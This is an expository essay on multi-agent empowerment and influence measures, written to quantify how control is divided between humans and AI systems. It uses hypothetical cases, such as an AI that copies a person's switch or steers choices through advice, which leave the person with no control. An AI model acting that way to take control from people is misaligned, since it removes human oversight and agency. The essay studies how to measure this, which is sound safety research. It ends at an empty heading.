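# Multi-agent empowerment and the balance of control between humans and AI systems

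## What empowerment measures and why a second agent changes it

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over what happens to it next. In this field, an agent is anything that senses and acts, such as a bacterium, a person, a robot or a computer program. The measure comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication, and its unit is the bit. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed it as an all-purpose drive for animals and machines. Sugar is good for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person, and they argued that each of these goods gives its owner more options. An agent that sought situations with many options would then not need a separate goal for each occasion.

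Some AI researchers now want to use empowerment to build assistants that help people without first working out what those people want. Others want to use it to measure power itself. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes two worries behind this second use. The first is that agents that pursue their objectives optimally tend to acquire power, for a wide range of objectives. The second is that human control may erode through many small transfers, each unremarkable by itself. Both uses involve at least two agents in the same world, but the 2005 definition covers only one.

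### From actions to bits

A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment. A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. Suppose that an observer sees the state S′ that follows an action A, but does not see the action. The *mutual information* I(A;S′) is the number of bits that S′ reveals about A on average:

I(A;S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|A)

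H stands for entropy, which is uncertainty measured in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, and a certain outcome has none. The formula takes the uncertainty about what will happen and subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the action is known, which gives the amount of uncertainty that knowing the action removes.

Mutual information depends on how the agent happens to behave. If it always presses the same button, the observer has nothing to learn, whatever the other buttons would have done. *Channel capacity* removes that dependence. It is the highest mutual information that any probability distribution p(a) over the actions could produce, and engineers use it for the fastest rate at which a noisy line can carry messages reliably. Klyubin and colleagues treat the world as such a line, with the agent's actions at one end and the agent's own sensor at the other. Empowerment in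 state s is the capacity of that line:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A;S′)

An agent with four actions that each reliably lead to a different outcome has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If two of the actions lead to the same outcome, only three outcomes remain and empowerment drops to about 1.58 bits. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), the standard introduction to the subject, shows that in a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach. An "action" can also be a whole sequence of steps. On an open grid, an agent that can step in four directions or stay put has 3,125 different five-step sequences, but these end on only 61 squares, which gives 5.9 bits. From the closed end of a narrow corridor, the same sequences reach only 6 squares, or 2.6 bits. When outcomes are noisy, counting them no longer works, but a standard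 iterative procedure, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, can compute empowerment.

An agent's empowerment depends on what S′ includes. Klyubin and colleagues count two actions as different only if the agent perceives different results. Turning a page with the left hand or the right counts as one action if the agent sees only the page, but as two if it also feels its hands. Even if a neurosurgeon notices that a patient can make a certain neuron fire, the patient's empowerment does not include this ability unless the patient perceives some result. Many later papers let the agent sense the whole state, which removes the sensor from the notation, but someone still has to decide what the state contains.

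The distribution p(a) in the formula doesn't describe anyone's behaviour either. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin et al., 2020), which presents an early assistant built around human empowerment, calls it a probing distribution and notes that it never generates the behaviour itself. It works like a test signal an engineer sends down a line to find out what the line can carry. A prisoner with an unlocked door and no wish to leave therefore has the same empowerment as one who is about to walk out.

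### What an agent could do and what it does

For some purposes, researchers want to measure the influence an agent actually exerts. *Effective empowerment* is the mutual information between an agent's actions and later states under the policy it actually follows, with no maximization. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis et al., 2024) introduced the term. Its version sums, over time, the mutual information between the human's current action and the state a random number of steps later, with less weight on the distant future. The motive was largely practical, since an assistant that learns by watching people has samples of what they do but not of the cleverest thing they might have done.

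*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a coding assistant built on a large language model. While a programmer types boilerplate, the next characters are easy to guess, so the keystrokes carry little information about where the program is going. The assistant should write those stretches and then stop. The researchers trained it on human-written programs, picking a random point in each and selecting the longest continuation that a language model rated as likely enough. In a study, 18 programmers preferred the assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often. This is decent evidence that people like an assistant that stops when the code starts to depend on their own choices. It is weaker evidence about empowerment itself, because the training uses predictability as a stand-in and never computes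 a capacity.

The two quantities are easy to confuse, even for people who work with them. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) explains effective empowerment with two agents in two locked rooms, only one of whom has a key. It states that the agent with the key has higher effective empowerment even if it never chooses to leave. This seems wrong under the paper's own formula, because a key that the policy never uses adds nothing to the mutual information, and the example fits the capacity instead.

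Effective empowerment depends on how much a person's actions vary. Someone who wants the light on every evening, and switches it on every evening, scores 0 bits despite getting exactly what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make the general point that a person who pursues a known goal efficiently acts with little randomness, whereas a high score requires actions that an observer could not have predicted. A low score may therefore mean that someone has lost control, or only that they consistently choose the same action.

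### The lamp with two switches

Picture a staircase lamp with one switch at the bottom and another at the top. In the usual household wiring, moving either switch changes the lamp. A human holds the bottom switch and an AI system holds the top one. Write each position as 0 or 1. The lamp is on when the positions differ and off when they match, which logicians write as

lamp = human switch XOR AI switch

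where XOR means "one or the other, but not both". Let S′ be the lamp and nothing else.

Suppose first that the AI system leaves its switch at 0. The lamp then follows the human's switch, so each of the human's two actions has a different, certain outcome, and the human has 1 bit of empowerment. If the AI's switch stays at 1, the lamp's response is reversed, but the human still has 1 bit as long as they know the AI's setting, which they can learn by trying their own switch once.

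Now suppose that before each round the AI system tosses a fair coin and sets its switch accordingly, out of the human's sight. The lamp then comes on half the time whether the human chooses 0 or 1. Uncertainty about the lamp is 1 bit both before and after one learns the human's action, so the mutual information is 0 for every p(a). The human's empowerment, which is the maximum of these values, is therefore also 0, even though the wiring has not changed.

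There are cases in between, and a few are worth having side by side.

| What the AI system does | What the human sees before acting | Human's empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves its switch in one position | The AI's switch | 1 bit |
| Sets its switch by a fair coin | The AI's switch | 1 bit |
| Sets its switch by a fair coin | Nothing | 0 bits |
| Chooses 0 nine times in ten, at random | Nothing | about 0.53 bits |
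| Moves second and copies the human's position | Anything | 0 bits |

The coin toss does no harm to a human who can see its result, because they can adjust their own switch to it. The copying policy is worse because, although it has no randomness and the human may know it perfectly, the two switches always match and the lamp stays off.

Wherever the table gives the human more than 0 bits, effective empowerment can be lower than the table's figure. With the AI's switch fixed at 0, a human who chooses each position half the time generates the full bit, a human who chooses 1 a tenth of the time generates about 0.47 bits, and a human who never touches the switch generates 0 bits.

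Together, the human and the AI system always have 1 bit of empowerment. A single planner who set both switches could turn the lamp on or off at will, and the AI system's policy would not matter because the maximization now runs over its actions as well. All of these results assume that S′, what the human later sees, includes only the lamp. If it also includes the switches, the human scores 1 bit under every policy in the table, because they can see their own switch move. Klyubin and colleagues' example of the page-turning hands raised the same issue, but here the choice of what to include in S′ determines whether a person with no control over the light counts as powerless.

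### Human empowerment needs an AI policy

So there is no answer to the question of how much empowerment the human has at this lamp until someone specifies the AI system's policy and what the human knows of it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues build the first of these into the notation. They write the human's empowerment as a function of the robot's policy π_r, and obtain the human's channel by averaging over what the robot might do:

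p(s′ | s, a_h) = sum over a_r of π_r(a_r | s) · P(s′ | s, a_h, a_r)

In this formula, a_h and a_r are the human's and the robot's actions, and P is the physics of the world, which here is the wiring. For the coin-tossing AI system, the sum is one half for "on" and one half for "off" whichever position the human chooses, so the channel carries no information.

An older result from Salge and colleagues covers how empowerment depends on what an agent knows. They compare an agent that knows the state of the world before it acts, one that knows only a rough context, and one that knows neither. Average empowerment stays the same or falls from each agent to the next. In the lamp example, the hidden part of the state is the position of the AI's switch, and the human's average empowerment is 1 bit if they know that position and 0 if they don't. *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal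 Utility for Collective Behaviour* (Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, 2007) reports a milder dependence in a grid world with two agents, where empowerment varied with how much the agents interacted and how much information they shared.

The 2005 definition of empowerment covers environments of every kind, so the calculation above can formally treat an AI system as part of the human's environment. But a developer can retrain an AI system overnight, and the human's empowerment then changes even though every object is where it was. The human's empowerment also depends on how the AI system acts, and the AI system's empowerment depends on how the human acts, so neither can be calculated before the other. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, note that the single-agent formulation does not extend directly to interacting agents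 whose actions interfere with the others' channels. They recompute each agent's probing distribution in turn, holding the others fixed, until no agent can increase its own empowerment by changing its distribution. This is one way to resolve the circularity, and it requires an assumption about how every agent behaves.

The dependence on policy matters most when an assistant chooses its policy to raise the human's empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case where this backfires. A human has four possible goals, three time steps, and a board of seven toggles that serve none of the goals. Under one robot policy, the toggles work but the routes to the goals are blocked. The human can flip one toggle or none at each step, which gives 8 options per step, 512 distinguishable histories and 9 bits of empowerment. Under the other policy, the toggles are frozen and the goals are open. The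 human can reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or none, which gives 13 histories and about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximizes empowerment picks the first policy, so the human cannot reach any of their goals.

The example is artificial, and Myers, Ellis and colleagues do prove, in the other direction, that over a long enough horizon effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the average reward people obtain. Their proof assumes, among other things, that what people might want is spread evenly over all states of the world. The toggle board violates that assumption by design, and much of ordinary life probably does too, since most people care whether a room is clean, not where each grain of dust lies. Alexander Turner's POWER, a rival measure, starts from goals instead and averages the value an agent could attain over a range of them.

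Even in the lamp example, where the goals are plain, one number per agent leaves several questions open. If the human and the AI system both toss coins in secret, each has 0 bits but the pair has 1. How much do they control together, and where is that control if neither has it alone? If the lamp stays off, which agent influenced the other, and how could an outsider tell? An AI system that copies the human's switch has the whole bit and leaves the human with none. Must one agent lose control for the other to gain it, or can both gain? Finally, a human has 1 bit whether the AI system merely happens to leave its own switch alone or the human has padlocked that switch, so the number doesn't show how secure the human's control is.

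## The control that several agents have separately and together

When the human and the AI system each set their staircase switch by a secret coin toss, each has 0 bits of empowerment over the lamp, but someone who controlled both switches would have 1 bit. Communications engineers model a similar situation as a *multiple-access channel*, in which several senders transmit at once to a single receiver, as phones do to a mast. Here the agents are the senders, their actions are the signals, and the receiver picks up the state that follows.

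### Where the shared bit is

Let H be the human's action (and no longer entropy), A the AI system's action and Y the lamp. The *chain rule* of information theory splits the information that Y carries about both actions into two parts:

I(H,A;Y) = I(H;Y) + I(A;Y|H)

I(H;Y) is how much an observer who knows neither switch's position learns about the human's switch from the lamp. I(A;Y|H) is how much an observer who already knows the position of the human's switch learns about the AI's switch from the lamp. With both switches random, I(H;Y) is again 0, and I(A;Y|H) is 1 bit because anyone who knows the position of the human's switch can work out the AI's from the lamp. The total is 0 + 1 = 1 bit, as it should be.

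The bit is best read as belonging to the combination of the two positions and to neither position alone. The chain rule works in either order, and the whole bit appears in the term of whichever agent comes last in the sum. I(A;Y) + I(H;Y|A) is also 0 + 1, but the bit is now in the human's term instead of the AI system's.

*Joint empowerment* is the capacity of the channel from all the agents' combined actions to the later state. For the lamp, it is the highest value of I(H,A;Y) over every way the pair could choose its two switch positions. *Summed empowerment* is the sum of the agents' individual empowerments. Some papers call this sum "joint empowerment", which is confusing because the two can differ in either direction. If the agents set their switches by secret coin tosses, the sum is 0 bits and the joint empowerment is 1 bit. If both switches normally stay still and visible, each agent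 scores 1 bit because either could work the lamp, and the sum is 2 bits although the lamp has only two states. Each score is calculated on the assumption that the other agent keeps still, which is false for both once both use their switches.

Engineers have long studied how senders can share a channel. *Lecture Notes on Network Information Theory* (El Gamal and Kim, 2010) gives the solution for senders who act independently. A sender's *rate* is the number of bits it can send reliably per use of the channel. If the senders are a human and an AI, then for any given pair of independent action distributions, the human's rate can be at most I(H;Y|A), the AI's at most I(A;Y|H), and the sum of the two at most I(H,A;Y).

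For the lamp, all three limits are 1 bit, so one agent can have only the rate that the other leaves. If each agent has its own lamp, the shared limit is 2 bits and neither agent's rate limits the other's. Many devices fall between these cases, such as a display that shows whether 0, 1 or 2 of two buttons are down. Anyone who knows what one agent did can read the other's choice off the display, so each agent's own limit is 1 bit. But an observer who sees only a "1" can't tell which button is down, which lowers the shared limit to 1.5 bits. One agent can therefore have a full bit while the other has half a bit.

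### What coordination adds

The definition of joint empowerment assumes that the two agents can coordinate their actions, which a human and an AI system that cannot communicate could not do. *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, 2012) therefore computes two capacities, one for agents that act independently and one for agents that coordinate. The paper simplifies the problem to a single step from a fixed starting state, after which both agents see the whole outcome. Four of its examples, redescribed here as household devices, show how much coordination can matter.

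| Device | One agent, with the other's action fixed | Both, acting independently | Both, coordinating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lamps with a switch each | 1 bit | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| One lamp with two switches (XOR) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Display of how many buttons are down | 1 bit | 1.5 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Lamp that obeys if the switches agree and is otherwise random | 0.32 bits | 0.5 bits | 1 bit |

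Coordination helps most in the last row. Agents who choose independently disagree half the time, and chance then determines the lamp's state. If they always agree, they control the lamp completely. Coordination doubles the capacity here, which may be the largest possible gain for two agents. Capdepuy and colleagues explored a space of about 1.5 million channels with two actions per agent and four outcomes, as well as channels of other sizes. They found no larger gain, but they have no proof that none exists.

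In the button display, coordination raises the capacity by 0.085 bits, while the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much they coordinate, is only 0.082 bits. This puzzled the researchers, who had expected the gain to be no larger than the mutual information. They suggest that the shared information somehow counts twice. A simpler explanation seems to work. Coordination reduces the variety of the pair's actions by 0.082 bits, but it also reduces the information lost to the ambiguous "1" by 0.167 bits, because "1" now comes up a third of the time instead of half. The difference is the gain of 0.085 bits, which doesn't have to be smaller than the mutual information.

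Agents who act at the same moment can coordinate only through a common signal C that they both know beforehand, such as a plan or a clock. Capdepuy and colleagues prove that I(H,A;Y|C), the information the outcome carries about the actions beyond what the signal already contained, can never exceed the capacity of independent agents. By the chain rule, any control that coordination adds must then be in I(C;Y), the information the outcome carries about the signal. With the lamp that takes whichever setting both agents choose, two agents who always match convey 1 bit about their signal and no further information about their actions. High joint empowerment is compatible with almost any division of control between the agents. For example, if the signal is a recommendation from the AI system and the human always follows it, the pair has its full bit of joint empowerment, but the AI system alone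 decides whether the light is on for as long as the human keeps doing so.

The same analysis applies to bodies that bump into each other. Capdepuy and colleagues put two agents on a line of tiles, where each can step left, step right or stay. With two or more empty tiles between them, they have log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits together, the sum of what they have separately. With one empty tile between them, they have 2.92 bits if they act independently and 3 if they coordinate, because a coordinated pair can avoid stepping onto that tile at the same time, which would leave it to chance who gets there. When they touch, the figures are 2.5 and 2.58. Without the option to stay, the pair has 2 bits at every distance. The agents still collide, but the four combinations of moves lead to outcomes as distinguishable as when they are far apart. Agents lose control when different choices end in the same result,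 and a collision doesn't always have that effect.

### Do agents gain from company?

Grid-world experiments published by Capdepuy and colleagues in 2007 appear to show that agents can gain empowerment by getting in each other's way, provided they also share information. Two L-shaped agents moved around an 8 × 8 grid whose edges wrapped around. Each sensed its own position and received between 0 and 6 bits of information about the other's. Sharing more information raised empowerment only if the agents could collide, and collisions without shared information did not raise it. The researchers concluded that there is a natural drive towards collective behaviour.

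That conclusion seems too strong. The gains were less than 0.02 bits, and they were in a "blind" form of empowerment, in which an agent chooses its actions without knowing where it is. On a wrapped grid, the agent's final position reveals almost nothing about its last move. A neighbour it can bump into probably serves as a landmark. With noiseless sensors, an agent that knew its starting tile would have 2 bits from its four moves even if it were alone. So the benefit may come from making up for missing information, which an agent could do in other ways.

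In a further experiment, the agents moved at random and sensed only how crowded their surroundings were. Empowerment was highest at an intermediate density, where an agent had neighbours to sense and still had room to move. Finally, 1,000 agents on a 100 × 100 grid each moved towards whatever perception had given the most empowerment so far. They formed dense clusters, some inside a ring of other agents, and these patterns kept breaking up and forming new ones. But each agent sensed only the number of agents in the square around it, so a solitary agent could not change what it sensed, and the sensor's design therefore made empowerment impossible without other agents nearby.

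### Other agents as noise

The multiple-access model has one receiver that takes in every agent's signal. If each agent cares only about its own future state, the better model is an *interference channel*, in which every sender has its own receiver and signals from the other senders interfere with reception. Shah and colleagues base their measure on this model and use continuous actions such as pushes and turns.

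An agent that can push a little or a lot has infinitely many actions, and only noise limits how many of their results it can tell apart. When noise has the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution and adds to the effect of the agent's actions, the capacity is

½ log₂(1 + signal / noise)

where *signal* is the average power (the mean square) of the effect the agent's actions have on the state it senses, and *noise* is the average power of the disturbances. With a signal of 15 and noise of 1, the agent has ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits, as if it could reliably produce four different outcomes.

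Now add a partner with the same power. If the partner's actions affect the agent's state half as strongly as the agent's own actions do, they contribute an interference power of a quarter of 15, or 3.75. Shah and colleagues add it to the noise:

½ log₂(1 + 15 / (1 + 3.75)) ≈ 1.03 bits

If the partner's actions affect the state as strongly as the agent's own, the interference is 15 and the agent has about 0.48 bits of empowerment. The agent's own actions affect the state equally strongly in all these cases.

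Real mechanical systems are not this simple, so Shah and colleagues approximate them. They calculate what would happen over a short period if no agent did anything, and then how far a small push by each agent, at each moment, would shift every agent's final state. For two agents this gives

shift in x₁ = F₁₁u₁ + F₁₂u₂

shift in x₂ = F₂₁u₁ + F₂₂u₂

Here x₁ is agent 1's final state and u₁ is its whole sequence of pushes. The F's are blocks of one large matrix. F₁₁ and F₂₂ contain each agent's effect on itself, and F₁₂ and F₂₁ contain the agents' effects on each other. Agent 2's pushes reach agent 1 through F₁₂, and the method counts them as part of agent 1's noise.

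An agent can usually influence its state in several directions, some noisier than others, and has a limited power budget to divide among them. The best way to divide it is *water-filling*, which treats power as water poured into a vessel with an uneven floor, where the floor's height in each direction is the noise level. Suppose the budget is 5 and two directions have noise levels of 1 and 4. The water rises to level 5, so the quieter direction gets 4 units of power and the noisier one gets 1. If a partner's pushes then raise the first noise level from 1 to 6, the water settles at 7.5, and the agent should put 1.5 units in that direction and 3.5 in the other.

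But that change alters the noise its partner faces, so the partner should adjust too. Shah and colleagues therefore recompute the allocations in turn until no agent gains by changing its own, which makes the result a *Nash equilibrium*. In the one-dimensional example, power can go in only one direction, so both agents use all of it.

This equilibrium concerns only the test signals that determine each agent's empowerment score. When it acts, an agent picks the push that most increases empowerment at the next moment, assuming the others do nothing. An "egoistic" agent uses its own score, and an "altruistic" agent uses a chosen partner's.

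### Pendulums and flocks

In the first of Shah and colleagues' simulations, two pendulums hang side by side with an elastic tendon between their tips. Each agent turns its own hinge and senses its own angle. An agent has high empowerment when its pendulum is upright, because near that balance point a small push grows into a large difference in angle.

When both agents are egoistic and one has much more torque, the stronger one tends to swing up and stay there, and the tendon holds the weaker one back. Pursuing its own empowerment is enough to make the stronger agent dominant, even though its objective doesn't refer to the weaker one. With comparable torques, both can get upright together, but each then generally has less empowerment than a dominant agent has in the unequal case. Neither agent got upright with a torque below about 0.5 in the simulation's units.

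When the right-hand agent is altruistic and works for the left-hand one, the left pendulum reaches the upright position over a much wider range of torques than under egoistic control. The more torque the right-hand agent has, the less the left-hand agent needs to get its pendulum upright. A stronger partner can therefore suppress or help an agent, depending on what the partner maximizes.

The second simulation is a flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed and tend to turn towards their neighbours' heading. Each agent can also steer, and it senses its own heading. When the agents follow only the flocking rule, they line up and their average empowerment falls steadily. Egoistic agents keep much more empowerment and settle into two streams moving in opposite directions. Shah and colleagues contrast this with earlier simulations by Charlesworth and Turner, in which agents tried to keep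 many different views of their neighbours within reach and formed a cohesive, aligned flock. The two objectives are closely related, so much of the difference probably comes from what the agents sense.

In a flock of 100, every member except one "leader" worked to increase the leader's empowerment. That empowerment rose, and the leader flew against the rest, who aligned with one another and gave up their own freedom of direction. All members had the same abilities, so control became concentrated in the leader entirely because of the others' objectives.

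The demonstrations took place in two simulated worlds, with no people and no learning, but they show that the calculation is feasible for large groups. Although the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of agents, agents far apart in the flock had almost no effect on each other, so the method could skip most of those pairs.

### When the other agent is more than noise

The approximation treats actions as small pushes away from what would have happened anyway (*weak control*), so it may misjudge an agent that can change the situation drastically in one go. It also assumes Gaussian test signals and Gaussian noise. Without noise, a continuous system would have infinite capacity, so the researchers have to choose a noise level and a power budget for each agent. The number of bits depends on those choices, which makes comparisons within one simulation safer than absolute figures.

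Treating other agents as noise matters more for a human and an AI system. El Gamal and Kim discuss when this is right. For two equal agents with a signal of 15 and noise of 1, treating each other as noise gives the best possible total while the interference is weak, with a power of up to about 0.97. Above that, other schemes are often better, such as working out what the partner did and subtracting its effect.

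| Partner's effect, relative to the agent's own | Interference power | Bits per agent, partner treated as noise | Bits per agent, partner's signal worked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | (nothing to work out) |
| Half as strong | 3.75 | 1.03 | 1.08 |
| Equally strong | 15 | 0.48 | 1.24 |
| Four times as strong | 240 | 0.04 | 2 |

In the last row, the interference does no harm even though the partner has an overwhelming effect on the agent's state, because the effect is so large that the agent can identify it precisely. The human at the lamp keeps a full bit for the same reason when the AI system's coin toss is visible. Even taking turns, with double power during one's own turn, would give each agent 1.24 bits whatever the interference, which is more than the equilibrium gives in every row but the first. These figures come from communication theory, where sender and receiver agree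 on a code and use it over many rounds. A human would need to know an AI system's habits very well to come close to them. Still, treating a predictable partner as noise can badly understate what a person controls.

It can also overstate it. Shah and colleagues' test signals are fixed in advance and independent of one another, so no agent reacts to what another has just done. Their model therefore excludes the AI system that copies the human's switch and so leaves the human with 0 bits. In their framework, a partner's activity in a given state cannot raise an agent's empowerment, so a partner can help only by moving the system to a better state. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid some of these problems because both sides in their model respond to the state as it unfolds, but they have to take the robot's policy as given.

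## Measuring one agent's influence over another

An AI system can change what a person does by giving advice. Joint empowerment doesn't isolate this kind of influence, because it measures how the agents' actions affect the world, not how one agent's action affects another agent's next choice. Several other measures do cover that effect, but they give different values even in very simple cases, because some are based on what an observer would see, some on what an experiment would find, and one on what could happen if the influencing agent behaved differently.

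Suppose an AI system runs a screen by someone's front door. Every morning the screen shows either "umbrella" or "no umbrella", and the person then leaves with or without an umbrella. It rains on half of all days, and each day's weather is independent of the last. Let A_t be what the screen shows on day t, and H_t be whether the person then takes an umbrella.

### What an observer can see

If an observer records both for a year, the mutual information between the two records shows how closely they are related. But it is the same in both directions, so it can't tell who follows whom. Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, proposed *transfer entropy* in 2000 to deal with this. In its simplest form it is

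transfer entropy (A → H) = I(H_t ; A_t | H_{t−1})

Transfer entropy is the number of bits that the screen adds to a prediction of the person's choice by someone who already knows what the person did the day before. Fuller versions use more of the person's past. Schreiber tried the measure on the heart and breathing rates of a sleeping patient with apnoea. Time-delayed mutual information was nearly the same in both directions, but transfer entropy was larger from heart to breath than from breath to heart. Schreiber added that both rates could be responding to an outside trigger.

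*Directed information*, which James Massey introduced in 1990, covers a whole exchange. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, give it for n rounds as

I(A₁…A_n → H₁…H_n) = sum over i of I(A₁…A_i ; H_i | H₁…H_{i−1})

Each term in the directed information measures how much the screen's messages up to day i improve a prediction of the person's choice that day. Directed information obeys a conservation law. The amount from the screen to the person plus the amount from the person back to the screen equals the mutual information between the record of messages and the record of choices. If the AI system ignores what the person does, all of the mutual information is directed from the screen to the person.

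Both measures describe observed dependence. Suppose the AI system copies the weather forecast onto the screen, and the person never looks at the screen but hears the same forecast on the radio. The screen predicts the person's choice perfectly, and yesterday's choice doesn't help predict it, so both measures give 1 bit a day even though the AI system has no influence. Schreiber notes that one can also condition on a known common cause, but that works only if someone has thought of the radio and recorded the forecast.

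### What an experiment would find

*Information flow*, which Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani proposed in 2008, replaces observation with intervention. Write p(h | do(a)) for the probability of choice h when an experimenter sets the screen to message a, whatever the AI system would have shown. Then

flow (A → H) = sum over a and h of p(a) · p(h | do(a)) · log₂ [ p(h | do(a)) / q(h) ]

Here p(a) is how often the AI system itself shows message a, and q(h) is the average of p(h | do(a)) over its messages. In the radio case, changing the screen does not affect the person's choice, so the fraction is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and the flow is 0. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) points out that the same formula without the interventions is ordinary mutual information. The full version also lets the experimenter hold other variables fixed.

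Observation can also miss real influence. If the screen alternates between its two messages each day and the person always obeys, yesterday's choice already predicts today's. Transfer entropy is then 0, although an experimenter who changed the message would change the choice. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, found the same pattern in a cellular automaton, a row of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and its neighbours'. Much of the row settled into a repeating background, where transfer entropy nearly vanished but information flow stayed high. On average, the transfer entropy from a cell to its right-hand neighbour was 0.08 bits (0.19 after conditioning on the other neighbour), while the information flow was 0.52 bits. Lizier and Prokopenko regard both measures as correct, with transfer entropy measuring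 how much a source helps to predict what comes next and information flow measuring how much changing the source would alter it.

*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) objects that interventions perturb the system, which makes it unclear how far the result describes the system when nobody interferes. This is a practical problem with people. Someone whose screen starts to show random messages will soon stop trusting it, and the experimenter will then be studying a different relationship from the one they intended.

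Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a causal comparison into the training of artificial agents. Under their *social influence reward*, agent k earns more when its action changes what agent j is likely to do:

c = D_KL [ p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ sum over ã of p(a_j | ã, s_j) · p(ã | s_j) ]

In this formula, s_j is agent j's situation, a_k is the action agent k took, and ã ranges over the actions k could have taken. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, here in bits. So the reward compares j's behaviour after k's actual action with j's average behaviour over k's possible actions.

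Suppose the screen shows "umbrella" one day in ten, unpredictably, and the person always obeys. On an umbrella day, the message raises the probability of taking an umbrella from 10% to 100%, which scores log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits. Every other day scores 0.15 bits. The average is 0.47 bits, which equals the mutual information between message and choice. Jaques and colleagues prove that this equality holds in general, given the situation. But the measure is causal only if s_j includes whatever could affect both agents. If it left out the radio forecast, the person who never looks at the screen would seem to obey it. Jaques and colleagues could meet this condition because they had built the agents and could read their memories, which nobody can do with a person.

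Jaques and colleagues tested the influence reward in two games in which agents gather apples and selfish play harms the group. Groups with the reward collected more. One influencer learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so its movements signaled that there were apples the others couldn't see. In a version with explicit messages, the agents most influenced by messages also tended to collect the most, with correlations of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other. These agents learned how to respond from their own rewards, so they had reason to ignore useless messages. Jaques and colleagues warn that influence through actions can be uncooperative. They also suspect that honest messages depend on agents meeting repeatedly, so that a liar would lose its influence.

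### What could happen

*Transfer empowerment* is the capacity version of influence. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020), van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues define it as

E (k → j) = max over ω of I(a_k ; a_j′ | s)

where a_j′ is agent j's next action and ω is a hypothetical policy for agent k. Agent j's policy stays as it is. An earlier version by Salge and Polani measures the effect on what j senses instead of on what j does, so it also includes changes that j perceives but doesn't react to.

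The maximization matters when an agent has influence but doesn't use it. Suppose the screen shows "umbrella" every day and the person would obey either message. Since the message never varies, every measure that depends on the AI system's actual behaviour gives 0 bits. Transfer empowerment gives 1 bit, because the AI system could change what the person does by changing the message. The difference also affects training because, as van der Heiden and colleagues point out, agents can have high mutual information only if they keep varying their actions, even after finding a good solution.

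| Situation | Transfer entropy | Information flow | Social influence | Transfer empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person ignores the screen but hears the same forecast | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Person obeys a screen that shows the forecast | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Person obeys a screen that alternates | 0 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Person would obey a screen that never changes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

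In the social influence column, the person's situation is assumed to include yesterday's choice and, if they heard it, the radio forecast. Directed information, averaged over a long run of days, matches transfer entropy in every row.

Even when a measure gives a full bit, it may be wrong to credit all of it to the AI system. Suppose the screen shows "same as yesterday" or "change" at random, and the person obeys. The simple formula for information flow gives 0 bits, because the person is equally likely to take an umbrella after either message. The full version, which holds yesterday's choice fixed, gives 1 bit, as do the other measures, which also take that choice into account. But the person's action depends just as much on yesterday's choice as on today's message, so the message alone doesn't predict it. *Information Flows?* (2015) criticises transfer entropy for crediting one source with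 influence that no single source has by itself. In the staircase lamp example, the one bit likewise belonged to the combination of two switches.

### Influencing and being influenced

Abel and colleagues measure how much an agent can be influenced. They define an agent's *plasticity* as the highest directed information from its observations to its actions over a given set of environments, so an agent that always does the same thing has zero plasticity.

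The paper's first result is that plasticity is the mirror of empowerment. Its model treats agents and environments as the same kind of object, since both take in a history and produce a signal. The environment's influence on the agent is therefore the agent's plasticity, and the agent's influence on the environment is the environment's plasticity. The proof is little more than relabelling, but the result is useful when the environment is another agent. An AI system's influence over a person then equals the person's responsiveness to the system. If the person never looks at the screen, no AI system can influence them through the screen, however capable the system is.

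The second result is that a single agent's empowerment and plasticity limit each other. Over the same period, their sum can't exceed the number of steps times log₂ of the number of possible observations or possible actions, whichever is smaller. (The printed formula counts one step too few, but the argument works with the full count.) This follows from the conservation law, because influence in the two directions shares the limited information the signals can carry. With two possible messages and two possible choices each day, the limit over ten days is 10 bits. If the screen determines all ten of the person's choices, the person has no influence on the screen over those days.

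Abel and colleagues illustrate the tension with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, a coin toss sets the light and the lever does nothing, so the mouse receives the most new information and has no control. In the rightmost room, the lever controls the light completely, so the light gives the mouse no new information. From left to right, the rooms in between gradually give the mouse more control and less new information.

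The theorem concerns the information that actually passes between a particular agent and a particular environment, so it is a result about effective empowerment. Both capacities can still be high at once. For example, if the screen always repeats the person's last choice and the person always copies the screen, either could steer the other completely, but together they repeat the first message forever. An agent can also listen in one period and act in another. The limit covers only what passes between the person and the screen, so someone who takes the screen's advice may well gain control over something else, such as whether they get wet.

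### When influence takes control away

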